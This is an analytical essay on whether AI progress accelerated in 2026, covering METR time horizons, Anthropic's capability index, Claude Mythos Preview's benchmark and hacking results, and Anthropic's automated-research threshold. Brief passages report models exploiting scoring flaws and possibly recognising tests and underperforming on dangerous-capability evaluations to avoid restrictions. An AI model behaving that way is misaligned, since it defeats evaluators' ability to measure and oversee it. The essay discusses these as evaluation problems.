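More computing during the test has a similar effect. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts will solve it about 64% of the time if it can make 20 independent attempts and a program recognises the right answer. The success rate is almost thirteen times higher, although only the computing budget has changed. The danger could still be real, because an attacker can buy the extra attempts too. That danger should rise as computing gets cheaper or the attacker's budget grows, and evaluators can estimate both effects before the next model arrives. A plot of score against spending would be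 more informative than a single score.

Leaked answers are harder to detect. If a fifth of a benchmark's answers are in the training data, a model that would otherwise score 50% may score 60%. *AI in 2025* describes apparent progress as an unknown mixture of real improvement, hidden contamination and training aimed narrowly at the tests. Models can also raise their scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR searches its runs for signs of this and has several people review the suspicious ones.

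### Real jumps that the tests miss

Saturation can make an acceleration look like a plateau. If β is 1, METR's formula predicts that a model with a 40-hour time horizon will complete about 15 of 19 tasks that each take about ten hours, and that a model with a 100-hour horizon will complete about 17. Luck could easily produce a difference of two tasks, so the two models might get the same score. By May 2026, METR was warning on its page that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks in the November update were partly a remedy for this, but a set of tasks that stays useful for two years when time horizons double every seven months stays useful for only about a year when they double every 3.6 months.

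The fitted curve can hide improvements too. METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to all task lengths, so getting better at very long tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower a model's 80% time horizon. This can make the charts confusing to compare. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% chart showed a burst of progress followed by a return to the old pace, while the 50% chart had no such slowdown. Both charts use the same runs, so they aren't independent evidence. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures.

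Weak elicitation, meaning a poor attempt to bring out what a model can do, also hides jumps. A new model may need different tools or a larger budget than its predecessor, and METR takes at least a week or two to set up and complete a measurement. Tests run on release day with last year's harness will tend to underestimate the newest model most. Attackers can spend months trying to bring out what the same model can do.

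Models may also recognise that they are being tested. According to METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Models often noticed that their surroundings looked fake. A model that notices a test may still do its best, and most capability tests give it little reason to hold back. Tests of dangerous abilities are the most likely exception, because a model might avoid restrictions by failing them. If a model did underperform deliberately, repeating the test would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

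### Checks that would catch these errors

Evaluators can prevent most arguments about which trend a model has left by writing down a baseline before the results arrive. They can publish the expected score, its margin of error, the budget and harness, and how large a surprise will count as a jump. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Because this was in writing, readers could see in March how far Opus 4.6 had changed her mind. As with thresholds, evaluators who choose the baseline afterwards can pick one that suits them, especially if they have many benchmarks.

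Evaluators can rerun older models under the new test conditions to see how much of a score increase comes from the new model and how much from the set-up. Suppose last year's model scored 30% with the old harness and this year's scores 52% with a new one. If last year's model scores 44% with the new harness, the harness accounts for 14 of the 22 points. Evaluators can also run older models on a new set of tasks to relate its scores to those from the old set. They would need several older models for this, since one could be unusually good at the new tasks, and developers would have to keep retired models available to them.

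To avoid saturation, a test needs tasks that the best current model usually fails, and it must be able to measure at least two or three more doublings. Evaluators should keep the tasks private, replace some of them regularly, and time people on the longest ones, even though a 50-hour task takes someone more than a week. Cotra doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because projects that take months usually divide into shorter pieces. She mentions a colleague's proposal to measure very large tasks by how long a team of people would need.

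The most useful additional measures are those that go wrong for different reasons. Todd favours companies' revenue, because customers have little reason to pay for inflated benchmark scores. But combined revenue growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. If one company has 90% of the market and grows 3.5-fold a year while another has 10% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company's share of the total rises each year.

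Another way to measure progress is to track real discoveries, such as software flaws and new algorithms. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched records of such discoveries for signs of an acceleration. Nobody can train a model on the answer to an unsolved problem, and a new algorithm either works or doesn't. But the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking, so a rise could mean that more people have started using the same models.

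## Claude Mythos Preview: was April 2026 a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was skilled at hacking, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source projects that would use it to secure software. The model's system card, Anthropic's report on its abilities and risks, also described a rise in general capability well above the company's earlier trend. The evidence that this was a jump is good, and it is strongest for one kind of hacking. Later models stayed above the old trend but did not clearly move further above it. This suggests a single step up, although the scores are too noisy to rule out a faster rate of progress as well.

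### Five months early on Anthropic's index

Anthropic built its version of the capabilities index, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. With Mythos Preview, it introduced a check that compares the recent rate of progress with the earlier rate. The company uses this check mainly to rule out an AI-driven speedup when general progress hasn't accelerated. If progress has accelerated, someone still has to find out why.

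Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above a line through Anthropic's leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the model reached its score about five months early.

Those 5.8 points are uncertain. When Anthropic recalculated the index in June, Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The old line gives about 153, which is outside the interval. But the interval probably understates the error, because Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the tests moves the result only half as much as choosing a whole new set of tests would. If the index behaves like an average, the interval should be about twice as wide, and its lower end would be about 153.5, almost on the old line. Some of that error would cancel, because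 a selection of benchmarks that raises Mythos Preview's score may raise the older models' scores too.

Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is imprecise. The index alone makes a jump likely, but with more uncertainty than the published error bars show.

### Why the slope ratio came out as both 1.86 and 4.28

Anthropic calculates the slope ratio by fitting one straight line to its leading models before a chosen break and another to those after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breaks. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

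The larger ratio depends almost entirely on one new model, Mythos Preview, announced 61 days after Opus 4.6. A three-point error in its score would change the later slope by about 18 points a year. If the slope were measured over the 134 days since Opus 4.5, the same error would change it by only about eight. The slope also depends on the announcement date. On the published chart, Mythos Preview was about nine points above Opus 4.6, or 54 points a year over 61 days. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been 36 points a year.

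A one-off gain can also produce a high slope ratio, even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. If progress had continued at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview had gained an extra 5.8 points once, the total gain would have been about 8.1 points in 61 days. That is 48 points a year, more than three and a half times the old rate. So neither published ratio is enough to distinguish a one-off gain from a faster pace. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

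Anthropic sensibly checked whether the ratio held up when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it is released. The size of the bend still varied a lot with the data and method.

### What Opus 4.7 adds

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the old trend line, which puts it less than a month ahead of the trend and well within the margin of error.

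This result makes it less likely that a change in the benchmarks or the testing software inflated all of Anthropic's recent scores, because such a change should have raised Opus 4.7's scores too. Whatever raised Mythos Preview's scores had not yet reached Opus 4.7, the company's next public model. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the new model's system card, concludes that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could make use of its extra size.

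Opus 4.7 can't show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. Staff had used Mythos Preview internally before the announcement, but Opus 4.7 probably came too soon to benefit much from it. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that set a new high. This rule is reasonable for tracking the most capable models, but it lets a weaker model land exactly on the old trend without lowering the ratio.

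### The time horizon could not settle it

METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If time horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, a model on the trend would have reached about 18 hours by April, and a model five months ahead of the trend would have reached about 49. Both figures are inside METR's interval, and METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The result is therefore compatible with either normal progress or a large jump.

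### The hacking results

The clearest comparison comes from a test based on an old version of the Firefox browser. Evaluators gave each model 50 types of crash and asked it to turn one into a working attack that could read and copy a secret file, with five attempts for each type, or 250 in all. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview produced a full working attack in 70.8% of attempts, Opus 4.7 in 1.2%, and Opus 4.8, the next model in that series, in 8.8%. Yet on a common set of tests for the general index, Opus 4.7 was only 4.2 points behind Mythos Preview.

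Almost every success exploited the same two bugs, so the percentages from the 250 attempts mostly measure how reliably Mythos Preview could repeat a couple of attacks, rather than how many different attacks it could carry out. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do, so a success was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

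Outside researchers found a jump too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

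Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch found that they were partly right, because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests people first used for the comparison were also nearly saturated.

The evidence of a jump is much weaker for finding software flaws than for exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but people were also searching much harder because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model. At the software project curl, whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer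 saw no sign that it found more than those tools had. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was probably better mainly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

### An attack from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated attack on a company network described earlier. *How good is Mythos?* reports that it was the first model to complete the attack. According to Epoch AI, the April version also completed the institute's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all of its attempts.

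Hackers have to combine many skills, and one failure can end an attack. As in the ten-step example near the start, small gains on each step can cause a sudden rise in completed attacks. If an attack has 32 independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 98% raises the share of attacks completed from 3% to 52%, though a general index might barely change.

The end-to-end result is also easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on choosing a baseline or weighting hundreds of benchmarks. No model had finished the attack before, and this one did. That is much better evidence about potential harm than a general score, but weaker evidence of a break in the trend, because steady progress could have produced it.

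Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison. At best, Mythos Preview succeeded six times, while GPT-5.5 succeeded twice. If the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least that much about one time in 12. GPT-5.5's successes make it less likely that this ability depended on something unique to Mythos Preview.

The simulations were easier than many real networks. Outside testers who examined an early version of the model for Anthropic noted that their simulations had no active defenders and little security monitoring. That version failed to complete an attack on simulated industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. But its results were still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computation, so a determined attacker might have got further.

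The cyber evidence was clearer than the general index, at least for turning known flaws into attacks. The estimated leads were similar, at seven months and five, and Epoch's interval was wide. But the cyber case is stronger because several different tests changed sharply, including some by outside groups. The jump is less certain for hacking in general.

### Three times the old rate, but not five

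Anterola and colleagues propose a common rule for deciding when AI progress has sped up enough to require action. They want it to apply to every company, using each company's own trend. The rate of progress at a company's latest leading model, n, is

r_n = (C_n − C_(n−k)) / (t_n − t_(n−k))

where C is a model's score, t is its release date, and k is how many leading models back the comparison goes. A model crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline over at least three months. The three-month minimum prevents two releases a few weeks apart from triggering the rule.

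Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so they measure from Opus 4.5, two models back. Scores read off Anthropic's chart rose from 145 to 161 in those 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The baseline is the rise from 122 to 138 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Measured from Opus 4.6, the ratio is 3.29.

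That baseline depends on just two models. Anthropic's line through eight models gives 13.6 points a year, and using that rate instead raises both ratios by about a fifth.

| Measured from | Points a year | Ratio with a baseline of 16.4 | Ratio with a baseline of 13.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (134 days) | 43.6 | 2.66 | 3.20 |
| Opus 4.6 (61 days) | 53.9 | 3.29 | 3.96 |

Every ratio in the table is between two and five, so whether Mythos Preview counts as a jump depends on the threshold. Mythos Preview scored 161. With the baseline rate of 16.4, a model released on the same date would have needed a score of about 157 for the rate since Opus 4.5 to be twice the baseline, and about 175 for it to be five times the baseline.

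These scores are also strong evidence that the ratio is below five, but they can't firmly establish even a doubling. Suppose each score could be off by four points either way, about the margin Anthropic gives for its later models, and the errors are independent. The ratio of 2.66 would then have a margin of about 0.9 either way, a range that includes two but stops well short of five.

Anterola and colleagues chose a high multiple to find a minimum standard that every company's existing wording already implies. Such a standard is easier to adopt because companies have in effect accepted it. But this one would miss a great deal, because progress could continue at four times the old rate for years without triggering it. Mythos Preview would have needed to make almost two years of normal progress in 134 days to cross the line.

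Anthropic's own threshold requires both a doubling and that AI plausibly caused it. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not met the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It interviewed the people who had worked on the model, and they attributed the gains Anthropic could identify to human research, with little help from the AI models of the time. The company also pointed out that a model's score reflects the tools its developers had while building it, so any help Mythos Preview gave to research would appear only in the scores of later models.

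The cause of the faster progress matters if the worry is that AI will keep accelerating its own development, but it matters much less for other dangers. Anterola and colleagues observe that faster progress leaves less time to prepare for hacking or biological weapons, whether people or machines are responsible for it. A developer could reasonably use the cause to predict what comes next while responding to the faster progress either way.

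### What later models showed

People have offered four main explanations for the step: a larger model, advances by human researchers, the choice of benchmarks, and a one-off outlier. Several could be true at once. Anthropic's later scores help distinguish between them, but scores from different reports are only roughly comparable because Anthropic refits the index with each release.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | AECI | Position relative to the old line |
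|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 154.1 | 1 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | By early June | 155.5 | On the line |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | About 6 points above |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 5 to 6 points above |

The positions for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are estimates that extend the old line at 13.6 points a year.

Model size may explain why Mythos Preview was the first to rise well above the trend line, but a model outside the Mythos tier has since reached the same level. Until July, size seemed to explain the pattern well, because a larger tier would bring a one-off gain while smaller models carried on as before. Mythos was reportedly a new, larger tier, and both Mythos models were well above the line while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on it. Then Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5, making it the first Opus model above the trend.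 Opus 5 came about three months after Opus 4.7 and scored eight points higher, when the old pace would have added three or four.

However, Anthropic judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking and less useful for open-ended biological research. In a 24-hour protein-design project, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs requested. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. A larger model may therefore have kept some advantages that the general index does not show.

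Human research advances would explain the later scores fairly well. A better training method could appear first in Anthropic's largest model and spread to the smaller ones after a few months. It is harder to explain why Opus 4.7 and 4.8 didn't benefit, unless Anthropic had mostly finished them before the method was ready or the method at first helped only large models. This explanation is plausible, but the public mostly can't check it, because Anthropic shared the details only with external reviewers to protect its research.

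Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, and its own research tests show why. In a task to speed up the training of a language model, Opus 4.5 made training 16.5 times faster, Opus 4.6 34 times, and Mythos Preview 52 times, so the proportional gain was larger between the two Opus models than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But in a task that involved training a four-legged robot, the score rose by 1.5 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and then by 9.9 points with Mythos Preview. An index would show a big jump in April if many of its tests were like the robot task, but not if many were like the language model task.

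Ramez Naam, who also criticized the time horizon charts (see the previous section), rescaled Anthropic's scores to match Epoch's public index and found Mythos Preview less impressive. At least one older score on his chart does not match the public figure, so the result needs checking. Changing only the zero point and the size of a unit can't affect the slope ratio, just as converting a temperature chart from Celsius to Fahrenheit can't change how many times faster one month warmed than another. A rescaled chart can show a smaller acceleration only if the conversion is uneven or if the scores it uses as reference points come from different tests. That would be a real disagreement about benchmarks, and testing the same Anthropic models on public benchmarks hard enough for all of them would settle it.

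Later models don't remove this doubt, because Anthropic scored them with mostly the same internal tests. If those tests favour skills that Anthropic started training heavily before Mythos Preview, they will also favour Mythos 5. The doubt is weaker for hacking, because Epoch's cyber index uses many tests from outside Anthropic.

Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did not fall back to the old trend line, so Mythos Preview's high score was probably not luck. If the gain was real but unlikely to be repeated, later models should progress at the old pace from the new, higher level. Anthropic interpreted Mythos 5 this way, placing it on the old trend line shifted up by the Mythos Preview jump.

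By the point estimates, Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in 63 days, or about 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. But at twice the old rate it would have gained 4.7 points, and the difference of 2.3 points is much smaller than the error in either model's score. Anthropic called the result "inconsistent" with acceleration that builds on itself, but a single model measured this imprecisely can't support such a firm conclusion.

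The two paces become easier to tell apart with time because the gap between them keeps growing. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, was right on Anthropic's "Mythos-era trend", but that phrase doesn't specify how steep the trend is. Five months after Mythos Preview, a doubled pace would have put a new model only about six points higher than the old pace would have, which is about the size of the error in comparing two scores.

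## The acceleration at Anthropic: a gradual change near a threshold

Scores for Anthropic's public models were not enough to tell whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic never released. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's safety policy also sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress, provided AI is a plausible cause. By November the faster pace had lasted about a year, and outsiders had needed most of that time to assess it well.

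### A risk report with too little evidence

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key areas. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

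Part of that evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR noted elsewhere that Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so one miscounted person could shift a result by more than five percentage points. Even if all 19 respondents in a survey had said no, about 15% of their colleagues could have disagreed.

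METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could take over research completely. AI that makes human researchers much faster could also bring dangerous models sooner. METR therefore asked for leading indicators, signs of faster research that appear before finished models score higher on benchmarks. Anthropic had some internal monitoring for acceleration, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

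### What "four times as productive" means

In April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that the model had made its staff about four times as productive. The figure came from an opt-in Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic estimated that the productivity gain would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress. If so, the company was far from its threshold.

Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He took the claim to mean that AI helped as much as letting every employee work four hours in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Faster staff don't speed up research by the same factor, because they also need computing power for experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula is

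speed of research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

where each quantity is a multiple of its old value. With four times the staff speed and no extra computing, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which AI assistance does not speed up. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times the old rate. That is already close to a doubling, which would take a staff speed-up of only about 5.3.

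The exponent is uncertain, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff.

| Exponent for staff speed | Overall progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's statement implied that a doubling would take a speed-up of about 40 times, which is outside even this wide range. Either the company had a very different model of how research works, or "four times" did not mean what it seemed to. Greenblatt suspected the latter and guessed that the real speed-up was about 1.55 times, which by his formula would make overall progress only about 18% faster.

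He also disagreed with Anthropic's argument that any acceleration visible in Mythos Preview's scores must have come from earlier models and so did not count against Mythos Preview. If weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

People can also honestly report a large gain in speed while producing only a little more of value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but nobody would have bothered to build it without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about both speed and value. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. These answers may be too high, since an earlier METR study found that developers overestimated their time savings by 40 percentage points on average.

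If Anthropic's staff were answering about speed, and the same discount applied, their fourfold gain would correspond to a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value. Greenblatt's formula would then give overall progress of about 1.3 to 1.5 times the old rate. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that a noticeable acceleration was already plausible in April.

Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. A forum discussion of an argument by Kwa considers a researcher who used to spend half their time coding. If each project still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding can only double the number of projects and the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise would then mean much of the new code was for things people would previously have skipped. Some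 of Kwa's colleagues at METR did not accept his assumptions, but lines of code are still clearly a poor measure of progress.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, and it now rated the risk from automated research as "low" with less confidence than before. This time it used leading indicators, which pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", as Zinner quotes the report. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

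The private report was less reassuring. Its central estimate was an acceleration factor just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

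That seems right. "Less than two" accurately described the central estimate, but it would also have described an estimate of 1.2. Someone reading the public report in August could not have known that the company considered it plausible that it had already passed the threshold.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it by then, according to Zinner.

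### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR wrote that review as part of a larger investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, and data on training and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

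Access to unreleased models' scores mattered a great deal because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. With those scores, METR could plot such a model on the same chart as the public ones, dated from the day most employees could use it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic still controlled much of what METR could see and publish. It could decline requests for data, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. It could also redact any nonpublic information, although METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them. Anthropic removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", explaining that the information could help other AI developers move faster.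 METR could not describe some intermediate measures of progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

These terms were better in one respect than those of a lighter METR review, published in October, on whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed that entire review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less to redact. An evaluator who sees more confidential information can reach a better conclusion but may be able to show readers less of the reasoning.

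METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this, but readers have to trust its judgement more than if they could see the evidence.

### Why the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9

Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their public evidence comes mostly from the AECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier figure of 1.7 in the table, which Anthropic published in the system card for a Haiku model.

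| Basis | Recent rate of progress divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, before adding the latest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 |

Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate only a little, but it made a lasting change in pace more plausible than a one-time jump at Mythos Preview.

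The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how task difficulty is distributed. A rise from 50% to 60% is worth about four points under both the logistic formula given earlier for the Epoch index, with a slope of 0.1, and a bell-shaped distribution of difficulty with the same steepness in the middle. But a rise from 95% to 98% is worth 9.5 points under the logistic formula and 6.5 under the bell-shaped distribution. The newest models score near the top of many benchmarks, so the choice of distribution affects estimates of recent progress much more than estimates of earlier progress. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so better statistics alone won't settle which one to use, though harder benchmarks would help.

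Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would be a correction and 1.4 would be closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, and their high scores could make hard tests look easier than they are. The index would then understate Anthropic's recent gains. Testing all the companies' models on new private tasks would help show which explanation is right.

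The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. Suppose the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year and the recent rate was 1.9 times that, or about 26. If a more typical earlier rate would have been 16.4, the ratio falls to about 1.6. Anthropic's policy uses its fastest earlier pace, so its ratio is not quite the same measure as METR's.

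### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part at first. The estimate is subjective and very uncertain, and most of the reasons for it are redacted. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

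Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, though she took no part in her METR colleagues' investigation and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast. If staff and computing matter about equally in finding those improvements, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, the square of that increase. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so she raises her estimate to about ten times.

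Anthropic's staff had reported a similar figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. However, the similar figures imply different rates of progress, because Greenblatt's formula converts a 12-fold speed-up into about three times the old rate, while Cotra's reasoning converts roughly the same number into twice the old rate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

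Whether Anthropic had crossed the line also depends on the policy's other comparison, which requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would still be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has multiplied it by only about 1.7. With the other factors unchanged, the overall pace would have to reach 2.4 times the old rate to meet this requirement. Cotra's conclusion is natural if only the historical comparison counts, but a reasonable person could disagree based on the stricter one.

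She and METR agree that the acceleration matters. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

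### An announcement in a securities filing

Anthropic used the documents for its stock market listing to disclose that it had met the threshold. It revised them twice in about two weeks, and Zinner compares the versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

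METR published its findings on 5 November. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the system card's assessment covered only Mythos 5.2.

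Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much it expected progress to speed up, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. An official who followed the usual channels for safety news could easily have missed that a major AI company had met one of its own thresholds.

### Did the alarm work?

The best argument that it worked is that Anthropic acted before the doubling was certain. Benchmark scores lag behind the research, so a company that waited for its scores to clearly double would have been relying on even faster research when it raised the alarm. Anthropic had also let outsiders examine its private data, and they agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk.

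But the alarm came late by the company's own evidence. At double speed, the 118 days between 15 July and 10 November amount to almost eight months of progress at the old rate. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic mainly to better logging, security work and external review, so a false alarm would do much less harm than a miss. By the rule from detection theory, the company should then act even if it thinks the threshold has probably not been crossed. It already had enough reason to start in August, when its central estimate was just below two.

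Outsiders also can't tell whether the November decision was well founded. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made the conclusions harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. That is a fair reason not to publish a training method, but a weaker one for withholding the evidence from a government reviewer bound to secrecy, or for never publishing it, since much of it will be of little use to competitors in a year or two.

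The threshold did more to prompt Anthropic to act than to warn anyone else. As a further step, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If a new leading model arrives every two months, staff would go without it for less than a quarter of that time, and could keep using its predecessor. Anthropic was also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That delay should slow the company more than the two-week wait.

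### Telling which side of the line a company is on

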